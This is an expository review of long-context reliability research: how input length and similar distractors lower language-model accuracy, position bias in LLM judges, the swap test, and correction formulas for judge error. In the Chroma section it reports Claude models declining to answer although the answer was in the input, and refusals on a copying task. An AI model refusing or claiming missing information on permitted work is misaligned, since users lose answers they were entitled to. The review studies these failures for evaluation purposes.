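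*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme contrast. The model had to find a numeric code among 20, 50 or 100 distractors. When the distractors were codes with another label, such as "backup code", accuracy was 100% at all three numbers. When the distractors repeated the sentence containing the correct code but changed the number, accuracy was 0%, 7% and 0%. With 20 distractors of this kind, the model sees 21 identically worded sentences with different codes and has no way to tell which is right, so picking one at random would succeed about 5% of the time. The low accuracy therefore reflects the ambiguity of the question more than the model's ability. The result for labelled codes is more useful, though with only 15 attempts per setting, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

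A further test kept the total at 50 distractors and varied only the number of near-copies. Failures correlated more closely with the number of near-copies than with the length of the input. The paper proposes an effective number of distractors, which counts only those that the model could confuse with the evidence. The best-of-n formula makes this idea precise. If each distractor i has a small probability qᵢ of outscoring the evidence, the chance of an error is roughly the sum of all the qᵢ. One distractor with a probability of 5% then adds about as much risk as 50 distractors with a probability of 0.1% each. In this account, the risk of error depends on both the number of distractors and their similarity to the evidence, so an unweighted count is the wrong measure.

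Similarity also affects reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. In the more similar groups, accuracy was lower and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, which suggests that the extra reasoning was about distractors the models had treated as evidence. Rodionov and colleagues, by contrast, found that filler made reasoning shorter. A risk analyst who monitored the length of a model's reasoning for signs of trouble would have to watch for both increases and decreases.

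### Evidence that shares no words with the question

Distractors do harm by scoring nearly as high as the evidence, and the gap can also narrow if the evidence is hard to recognise. In most retrieval tests, the question repeats words from the evidence, so a model can succeed by matching them. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed this overlap. A typical question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. According to a later analysis by the software company Chroma, 72.4% of the question-evidence pairs need outside knowledge of this kind.

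GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short inputs but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, even though the text around the evidence was not chosen to mislead.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports two small models' scores on NoLiMa and on QA-1, an ordinary question-answering task. The last two columns compare results at 32,000 tokens with those at 4,000.

| Model and test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | Error multiplier | Odds ratio |
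|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Length does more harm on QA-1 when measured by the error multiplier, but more on NoLiMa when measured by the odds ratio, and much more for Qwen3-4B. The results differ because these models already fail most NoLiMa questions at 4,000 tokens, so their error rate on that test cannot double as length increases.

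### Chroma's study of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the broadest study of how the length and content of an input together affect accuracy. It covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma sells retrieval software, which helps keep inputs short, so it stands to gain from evidence that long inputs are unreliable. Hong, a researcher at the company, wrote the study with two of its founders, Troynikov and Huber. They published their code, so others can check the results. They report accuracy in charts, which makes it hard to calculate exactly how many times higher the error rate gets.

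Most of the experiments hide one sentence in a long text, either essays by Paul Graham or scientific papers, and ask a question about that sentence. The team tested each combination of hidden sentence and text at eight lengths, with the sentence in 11 positions. Each model's result for a combination at a given length is therefore based on 11 answers.

The first experiment varied how closely the evidence resembled the question. For each of two questions, the team wrote eight evidence sentences and measured their similarity to the question with software that represents meaning as a list of numbers. Scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.83, where 1 is the closest match. In short inputs, the better models found even the least similar sentences. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones. The question and evidence stayed the same at every length, so their difficulty alone cannot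 explain the decline. The result matches NoLiMa's, but this experiment tested a range of similarities and required less outside knowledge. Unlike the 2023 position experiment, it showed no notable effect of where the evidence appeared in the input.

In the second experiment, the team added zero, one or four distractors. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. One distractor gave advice from a professor, another gave the classmate's worst advice, and a third gave advice from a high school classmate. Adding one distractor lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Some distractors did much more harm than others, and the differences grew as the input got longer. The distractors were few and hand-written, so the study can show that the harm varies, but not how much it varies among distractors in real documents.

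The model families failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to state that they could not find an answer, and the Claude models gave the fewest invented answers. The GPT models gave the most, often confidently stating a distractor's content. A missing answer is easier to catch than a wrong one, as with the missing option numbers in the padding tests, so two models with the same accuracy could pose different risks.

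Chroma also varied the surrounding text. In the Paul Graham essays, models found sentences about scientific papers more easily than sentences about writing, which resembled the essays. In the scientific papers, the topic of the sentence made little difference. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text at random, although the team had expected a stray sentence to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma offers no firm explanation for this result. An evaluation that builds long inputs from unconnected sentences may therefore overstate how well a model will do on real documents.

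A fourth experiment used LongMemEval, a collection of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. The models answered 306 questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All did much better with the short version. Reasoning modes raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of two gardening events, although the dates were there. The comparison resembles a company's decision about whether to supply a whole file, but it changes length, distractors and the need to search at the same time.

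In the last experiment, the models had to copy a word repeated 25 to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". Accuracy declined with length in every model. The score measures how much editing the copy would need relative to its length, so it would not have declined if the error rate per word had stayed constant. Models placed the different word correctly more often when it came early. GPT-4 Turbo's word count was more accurate at about 500 words than at 50 to 250, so this error did not always increase with length. Some models produced words that were not in the input. Others refused, at rates of 2.9% for Claude Opus 4, 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 4.2% for Qwen3-8B. The scores exclude these refusals, so they understate how often models failed the task.

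### Whether distractors do more harm in longer inputs

Chroma varied input length and the number of distractors together, and concluded that distractors do more harm as the input grows. In NoLiMa, Modarressi and colleagues found a similar effect from a single distractor sentence, which cut GPT-4o's effective length from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. They define effective length as the longest input at which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-input score.

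The dilution formula does not predict this. In that formula, filler and distractors each add to the attention that the evidence loses, so a given distractor should matter less when a lot of filler is already present. One possible explanation is that in a short input, the evidence may outweigh the other text by enough that a distractor doesn't change the answer, while in a long input, filler has already removed most of that margin. If this is right, length and distractors fail the fourth condition for a workload factor, which is that separate effects combine by multiplication.

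Two studies with better control of length partly support this. *MUDDLE* (2026) keeps one source document and adds either distractors on the same topic or random documents of matching length. With gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, accuracy barely changed when random documents were added, but distractors lowered it at both input sizes, and more at the larger one. The effect was small and varied between models, and the study treats it only as an indication of direction. *UNREAL* (2026) found on NoLiMa that passages chosen by a search method harmed performance more than the same number of random passages, and that the gap widened as more passages were added. Because the number of distractors rose with the length, either could have caused the gap to widen.

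Gao and colleagues instead kept the length fixed and varied the share of distractors. They placed a passage containing the answer among Wikipedia passages of 100 to 150 tokens, at total lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and replaced filler or random passages with distractors on the same topic. For most models and question sets, replacing the first tenth of these passages caused a disproportionate share of the total loss of accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set, it caused 58% of the loss, compared with the 10% expected if accuracy fell linearly.

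A tenth of 128,000 tokens is roughly 100 passages, which is a large number of distractors compared with every other experiment here. The title of their paper, *The First Drop of Ink*, suggests instead that a trace of distraction is enough. The loss was also less abrupt than the drop in attention to the evidence. The team's measurements in Llama imply that about 97% of that drop comes in the first tenth.

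In these experiments, removing some of the distractors with software improved accuracy mainly because it shortened the input. The reduction in distractors itself helped substantially only when almost none remained. A company that halves the number of misleading passages in its inputs should therefore not expect to halve the errors they cause.

Newer models had less alarming results at much greater lengths. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests models with questions about networks of real-world data, surrounding the relevant part with irrelevant text. GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens, with no significant trend. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. That decline was not significant either, but if real, it would be an error multiplier of 1.4. The kind of added text had no clear effect. Gemini scored 88% with essays and 72% with code, but no two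 text types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Essays, code and encyclopedia articles are filler for most questions about a network, so these models did not have to distinguish the evidence from text that closely resembled it.

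## Order and position bias in models used as judges

In most of the tests so far, software could mark the answers because each question had one correct name, number or option. Summaries, translations and advice have no single correct answer. Human reviewers can assess them but are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a judge model, a language model that compares, scores or ranks the outputs of other models. The measured error rate then depends on the judge as well as on the system being tested. Changing the order in which the judge reads the answers can change its verdict.

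### Pairs, single scores and lists

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the most common methods of using a model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. With either method, the evaluator can give the judge a correct solution to check against. In list ranking, a third method, the judge reads three or more answers and picks the best or puts them all in order.

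The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, and ten systems make 45 pairs for every question. Single-answer grading needs only ten calls per question, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences and that scores may shift if the judge model changes.

In pairwise comparison, the judgment can depend on which answer comes first. The task resembles a multiple-choice question, where most models favour the first option. In list ranking, the judgment can depend on each answer's place in the list. A judge that grades one answer at a time has no answers to order, but its instructions still list the marking criteria and possible scores in some order, which could also affect the result. The experiments below do not measure that effect because they reorder the answers but not the criteria.

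Asking for scores does not remove position bias if both answers are still in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues asked judges for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-3.5 gave the same result in both orders 55.0% of the time, up from 46.2%, but GPT-4 did so 51.2% of the time, down from 65.0%.

### The swap test

Evaluators measure the effect of answer order with a swap test:

1. Give the judge a question with answer A first and answer B second, and record which answer wins.
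2. In a fresh conversation, give it the same question and answers with B first and A second.
3. Compare the winners by their content, whatever label each answer had.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and count how often the same answer won both times, how often first place won both times, and how often second place did.

Consistency is the share of pairs with the same result in both orders. The net preference for the first position is the share of pairs in which the first position won in both orders, minus the share in which the second position did.

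A judge can also contradict itself by chance, because most models choose their words partly at random. To separate chance from position bias, the evaluator runs each pair twice in the same order as well. Take three invented judges that each compare 100 pairs, without ties:

- The first-place judge always picks the better answer in 60 pairs, always picks whichever answer comes first in 20, and guesses in 20.
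- The guessing judge always picks the better answer in 40 pairs and guesses in 60.
- The mixed judge resembles the first-place judge, except that in ten of the 20 pairs that order decides, it always picks the second answer.

| Expected result | First-place judge | Guessing judge | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner after swapping | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First place wins twice | 25 | 15 | 15 |
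| Second place wins twice | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Different winner when the same order is repeated | 10 | 30 | 10 |

All three judges have a consistency of 70% when the order of the answers is swapped. The guessing judge contradicts itself just as often when the same order is repeated, so it has no position bias. For the other two, swapping the order produces 30 contradictions and repeating it produces only 10, so order accounts for the other 20. The net preference is 20 points for the first-place judge but zero for the mixed judge, because its preferences for first and second place cancel out. An evaluator who reports only the net preference would miss the mixed judge's bias.

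Real judges often favor a position without always choosing it. If a judge picks answer A with probability p when A comes first and q when A comes second, the pair adds p − q to the net preference but only (p − q)² to the difference between swapped and repeated contradictions. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, these are 0.2 and 0.04. A weak but steady bias is therefore much easier to detect in the net preference.

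### The 2023 results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare models' answers to 80 questions. They instructed the judges not to let the order of the answers affect their judgement. When the judges compared the small open model Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, swapping the answers changed GPT-4's result for 46.3% of the questions and ChatGPT's for 82.5%. When they compared Vicuna-13B with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, the figures were 5.0% and 52.5%.

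Zheng and colleagues generated both answers to each question with GPT-3.5, which made the answers similar in quality and harder to compare. The table shows the results of their swap test.

| Judge | Consistent | First place twice | Second place twice | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

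The GPT-3.5 judge strongly favoured the first answer here, but ChatGPT, also a version of GPT-3.5, favoured the second in Wang and colleagues' test. The two teams used different prompts and answers, which was apparently enough to reverse the bias. Claude's result also depended on the prompt's wording. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it chose the second answer in both orders more often than it chose the first in both orders. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A".

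In another test, consistency also varied by subject, from 86% for maths and coding questions to 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 often misjudged maths answers.

### The quality gap between answers

The most systematic study of order effects in judges is *Judging the Judges*, by Lin Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024). They tested 15 judges on 22 tasks, with over 150,000 evaluations of answers from about 40 models. The tasks came from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues' chat questions) and DevBench (software development tasks). The table gives six of the judges' consistency and preference scores, the latter running from −1 (always picks the first answer) to +1 (always picks the second).

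| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Preference, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Preference, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | +0.01 | 76% | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | +0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| o1-mini | 76% | −0.04 | 84% | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | +0.18 | 23% | +0.75 |

The team also ran a sample of comparisons three times with the answers in the same order. On average, at least 85% of a capable judge's repeated verdicts matched its most frequent one, and over 95% did for the best judges. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the judges' inconsistency.

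When judges compared three answers instead of two, consistency fell from 76% to 68% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 34% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Part of this drop comes from the list test itself, which used three orders and counted a judge as consistent only if the same answer won in all of them. A judge that guessed at random and never declared a tie would pass 50% of the time with pairs but only 11% with lists of three.

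Shi and colleagues found that the quality gap between the answers strongly affected consistency. Judges seldom changed their verdicts when one answer was much better, but often did when the two were close. However, the team calculated the gap from the same verdicts, counting every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge is consistent on 40% of pairs, this method can only give a win rate between 30% and 70%. Low consistency therefore keeps the measured gap small, which accounts for part of the correlation.

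The 2023 tests are less circular evidence for the conclusion because they compared models of known strength. GPT-4 was 98.8% consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, and 67.5% consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1.

Shi and colleagues found at most a very weak relationship between position bias and the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt. But they studied mostly ordinary chat answers, which are far shorter than a case file.

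### Judges from 2025 and 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, some released as recently as March 2026. They showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and measured position bias as the difference between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position. The next table gives this difference in percentage points for eight judges on MT-Bench, and each judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct.

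| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Correct verdicts, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 96.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 64.5% |

Newer models don't always have less position bias, since GPT-5.4 had more than GPT-4o (4.5 points). Qwen 3 8B had the most bias of all 21 models, yet it almost always gave the same verdict on repeated comparisons. A test that repeated comparisons without swapping the order of the answers would have made it look like the most reliable judge.

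Because this measure is a net preference, it can be low when opposite leanings cancel out. Norman and colleagues also counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. The median judge changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, the harder test. Inconsistency rose on the harder test for some judges and fell for others. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 3.3 times as high on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 42% lower.

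Judges are less consistent on specialised tasks. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers containing advertising. Swapping the order of the answers produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the best judge. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation, Mistral-Large was consistent on 61% of pairs when judging faithfulness to the original and 71% when judging consistency of style.

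A judge's position bias on one task is also a poor guide to its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small net preference for one position on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which the same model's verdict depended on order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one.

Reasoning models can still be inconsistent judges, although there is less evidence on this than on how they find documents, a task in which Li and colleagues found them almost immune to position bias. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in the seven models that had it, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results do not describe those models as people often use them. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4 on MT-Bench and about equally consistent on DevBench.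 In *With a Grain of SALT* (2024), the verdicts of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, agreed between the two orders with a kappa of 0.70 to 0.80. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and these values mean 85% to 90% agreement if the two verdicts are equally common.

Judges can also be inconsistent on long outputs when the order of the outputs is swapped. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that this inconsistency varied substantially between models and between its two sets of long texts. Those sets differ in content as well as length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

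### Why position bias differs from a workload factor

A judge model that prefers the first answer gives more reliable verdicts when the better answer comes first and less reliable ones when it comes second, so an evaluator can reverse the effect by swapping the answers. By contrast, in SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error, high stress raises an operator's error probability whichever fault has occurred.

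A standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, shows how this works. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the model can include a term for display order. Let d be the quality gap between two answers, b the judge's preference for first place, and P the probability that the judge picks the better answer. Then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = d + b if the better answer comes first, and d − b if it comes second.

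The table gives the judge's error rate for b = 1.

| Quality gap d | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of both orders | No position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 15.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Moving the better answer from first to second place raises the error rate by 38 percentage points when the answers are close in quality, but by only 4 when they are far apart. This matches the finding that inconsistency is greatest for near ties. Randomizing the order of the answers only partly cancels the bias, as the last two columns show. The judge still makes 1.15 times as many errors as an unbiased judge in the first row and 1.5 times as many in the last.

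The odds ratio between the two orders is e², or about 7.4, in every row. The evidence suggests that b is not a fixed property of a judge. GPT-4 had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the answer shown first on DevBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the one shown second. Analysts therefore could not measure b once and use it much like a factor in SPAR-H's corrected formula. They would have to measure it again for each judge, task and prompt.

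### Swapping, reasoning first and using several judges

The simplest remedy is to run every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. If the judge gives scores, the evaluator can average each answer's two scores. If first place always adds half a point, both averages rise by a quarter of a point and the bias cancels exactly. It cancels only in part if the bonus varies or if a good answer is already at the top of the scale.

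If the judge only names a winner, Zheng and colleagues recommend declaring a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Another paper titled *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this rule with five judges. It also tested having the judge reason step by step before its verdict, which takes one call instead of two. The table gives agreement with human verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

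| Judge | MT-Bench, one call | Swap and tie | Reasoning first | LLMBar, one call | Swap and tie | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
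| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

Swapping helped slightly on MT-Bench, where some pairs are true ties, but lowered agreement for every judge on LLMBar, because a tie always counts as wrong there. When order decides the verdict, a single call in random order is right half the time, while swapping produces a tie and is therefore always wrong on LLMBar. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points suggests that order decided its verdict on about 22% of pairs. The tie rule is still useful if a person reviews the ties, because those are the least trustworthy verdicts.

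Having the judge reason first never lowered agreement in this table, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement most. Combining it with swapping the answer order and a list of marking criteria raised agreement on MT-Bench to 69.5% for Claude and 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama's agreement to 53.5%.

Soumik calls position bias negligible in all five judges, at 0.04 or less on a scale from −1 to 1. He measured it with pairs of identical answers, which is an easy test. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 always declared a tie between identical answers but were strongly biased when the answers were only similar.

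Wang and colleagues' results show how much balancing the order of the answers helps when the number of judgements is fixed. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 52.7% of 80 questions when it gave scores before explaining them, and on 56.5% when it explained first. Agreement rose to 60.9% when six explained judgements in random order were averaged, and to 62.5% with three in each order. Balancing the orders therefore added 1.6 points, or about one question. It added 3.1 points for ChatGPT, which had more position bias.

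The team then used human verdicts for the 20% of questions on which the judge's verdicts conflicted most, and agreement rose to 73.8%. Part of this gain is automatic, because the team measured agreement against the majority human verdict.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly reduces only random errors. In a small study with 29 tasks and two OpenAI judges, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict over 50 attempts. On average, it took 11 attempts for a majority vote to match the 50-attempt result with 95% probability. Yagubyan randomized the answer order between attempts, so these figures reflect both chance and the effect of order.

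Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that more data doesn't correct a bias shared by every comparison. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the one shown second loses 60% of comparisons because of the judge's bias. Increasing the number of comparisons from 100 to 1,000 reduces the standard error from about 5 percentage points to about 1.5, but the estimate still centres on 60% instead of 50%.

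A panel of different judges can remove errors that its members do not share. If three judges each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority errs 10.4% of the time. In practice, judges' errors are related. Shi and colleagues found that three models from the GPT-4 family agreed with each other on over 85% of MT-Bench verdicts, excluding ties. A panel also needs one call per member, and if every member favours the answer shown first, the majority will too.

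None of these remedies guarantees that the verdict reflects quality. In Soumik's tests, four of the five judges chose answers with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human reviewers. Swapping the order of the answers does little to reduce this preference, because the formatting moves with the answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a strong preference for wordier answers in cheap judges but none in the most capable ones, and concluded that evaluators must test each judge.

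### How judge errors distort a measured failure rate

Wang and colleagues had models judge Vicuna's answers against ChatGPT's. If a failure is any question on which the judge did not prefer Vicuna's answer, then with ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna failed on 97.5% of questions when its answer came first and 17.5% when it came second. With GPT-4 as the judge, the failure rates were 48.7% and 76.2%.

Averaging the two orders gives 57.5% for ChatGPT and 62.5% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's average carries little information, even though the two judges seem to agree, because a judge that always picked the answer shown second would average 50% for any two systems.

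Many risk models need the rate of unacceptable answers instead, for which the judge marks each answer as a pass or a failure. Let f be the true failure rate, m the probability that the judge misses a failure, and a the probability that it gives a false alarm on an acceptable answer. The measured failure rate g is

g = f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × a.

If a judge misses 20% of failures (m = 20%) and wrongly flags 3% of successes (a = 3%), a true failure rate of 20% gives a measured rate of 18.4%. A true rate of 1% gives 3.8%, nearly four times the true rate, because about four in five of the recorded failures are false alarms.

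Missed failures can be just as serious. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer as correct. It accepted the wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when it reasoned step by step, and in 3 when it also had a correct solution. If a system's true failure rate were 10% and there were no false alarms, the measured rates would be 3%, 7% and 8.5%. These estimates are rough, since 3 out of 20 is compatible with a miss rate from 3% to 38%.

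Judge errors also distort the error multiplier for a long input. Suppose the true failure rate triples from 1% to 3% as the input grows, while the judge still misses 20% of failures (m) and marks 3% of correct answers as failures (a). The measured rate rises from 3.8% to 5.3%, so the measured multiplier is 1.4 instead of 3.

The judge may also have to read the long input, for instance to check a summary against a 300-page file. If the longer input raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 3% to 5% while the system's true failure rate stays at 1%, the measured failure rate rises from 3.8% to 5.8%. An analyst would then calculate a multiplier of 1.5 even though the system had not become less reliable.

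An analyst who knows m and a can correct the measured rate by rearranging the formula:

f = (g − a) / (1 − m − a).

To estimate the judge's miss rate m and false-alarm rate a, people must check a sample of its verdicts on answers similar to those being evaluated. When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the estimate of a. With a measured rate of 3.8% and m = 20%, a false-alarm rate of 2% implies a true failure rate of 2.3%, while a false-alarm rate of 4% implies one slightly below zero. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 3% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, requires about 1,100 answers that people have checked and found acceptable.

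## Benchmarks that trace many models over many lengths

Most of the experiments so far tested a few models on a few tasks and isolated one cause of error. A benchmark sweep tests many models on the same tasks at a series of lengths and plots a length curve for each. It shows how much the effect of length varies between tasks and models, and so whether one table of multipliers could work for all of them.

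These benchmarks are less controlled, because in many of their tasks a longer input also makes the question harder. Suppose a user asks how many contracts in a file have a notice period of more than 60 days. The model has to read 10 clauses correctly if there are 10 contracts, and 100 if there are 100. If it misreads each clause 1% of the time, whatever the length, its chance of at least one misreading rises from 10% to 63%. Measured accuracy would fall steeply with length even though context length had no effect on any single reading. An analyst whose users ask such questions may want this combined figure, but could not apply it to questions about one clause.

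### From needle tests to graph problems

In Greg Kamradt's needle-in-a-haystack test from 2023, a model has to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text. Current models nearly always pass. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Brazilian family of models, reports scores above 98% for most models, so Sabiá-4's developers moved to a harder test.

A perfect needle score is a weak predictor of performance on other tasks. *RULER* (2024) tested 17 models on retrieval, tracing chains of references, combining scattered facts and answering questions, with inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models had perfect scores on the ordinary needle test, but almost all of them got worse on the other tasks as the input grew. Common failures at large lengths included failing to ignore distractors, copying text from the input and answering from memory instead of using the input. *HELMET* added tasks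 closer to real use, such as learning a classification from examples in the input, but stopped at 128,000 tokens. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites *HELMET* as evidence that scores on artificial retrieval tests can be poor predictors of performance on such tasks.

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder needle test. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia) describes OpenAI's version. The model receives a long, artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for instance for a poem about tapirs. It must then reproduce one specified poem, such as the second, with a given code in front. The other tapir poems are strong distractors. An answer without the code scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the text matches the right poem.

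GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, gives the model a list of the one-way links between points in a network. The model has to find every point a certain number of steps from a starting point, or every point that links directly to a given one. A longer input means a larger network, so length and difficulty rise together.

For Stanford's leaderboard, Mai and Attia tested ten models on five tasks from RULER, MRCR and a collection of questions about novels, with 100 items per task. They capped the inputs at 128,000 tokens but counted every word as one token, so the longest inputs were well over 128,000 actual tokens. They point out that RULER lengthens its question-answering tasks by adding distractor documents. The leaderboard compares models under one length limit and does not trace how each model's scores change with length.

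### How ATLAS scores a length curve

Huang and colleagues, at Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, tested 26 models on 6,438 items covering eight abilities. They used eight lengths, doubling from 8,000 tokens to one million.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Pick out one of eight similar passages (MRCR) | 8,000 to 1 million |
| Aggregation | Combine facts scattered over the input | 8,000 to 1 million |
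| Reasoning | Follow links in a network (GraphWalks) | 8,000 to 1 million |
| Question answering | Identify the passages that answer a question | 8,000 to 1 million |
| In-context learning | Classify an item after reading labelled examples | 8,000 to 1 million |
| Code | Answer questions about a body of software or repair it | 32,000 to 1 million |
| Memory | Recall details from a long conversation | 8,000 to 1 million |
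| Holistic assessment | Answer difficult questions about long documents | Original lengths |

For each of the first seven abilities, the team plots a score from 0 to 100 at every length and joins the points with straight lines. The area under this curve, divided by the range of lengths, is the average score over the range. With lengths ℓ₀ to ℓₙ and scores s₀ to sₙ,

AUC = [Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2] / (ℓₙ − ℓ₀).

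This average gives the most weight to the longest intervals. Over the full range, scores at 256,000 tokens and above receive 82% of the weight. A model that scored 80 at every length up to 128,000 tokens and 40 at every longer length would average 80 over the shorter range and 47 over the full range.

ATLAS then averages the scores for the first three abilities and, separately, those for the next four. The overall score is the harmonic mean of those two averages and the score for holistic assessment, so one weak category lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

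The overall scores typically have 95% confidence intervals of one or two points either way. The intervals are much wider for a model's accuracy at a single length. Most tests have about 100 items per length, so a measured accuracy of 80% has an interval of about eight points either way.

### Decline and cliffs in the ATLAS results

Huang and colleagues define relative decay as the share of its overall score that a model loses when the range extends from 128,000 tokens to a million. The 26 models lost 24.3% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5%, and GLM-4.7, a Chinese open model run without reasoning, lost the most, at 60.5%.

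These percentages understate the effect of length. The average over the full range includes scores from the shorter range. Gemini 3.1 Pro's retrieval average, for instance, fell from 85.0 to 49.7, which implies that it averaged about 45 between 128,000 and a million tokens. The overall score also includes holistic assessment, whose score is the same in both ranges, so Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 26% overall despite losing 33% on the first group of abilities and 35% on the second.

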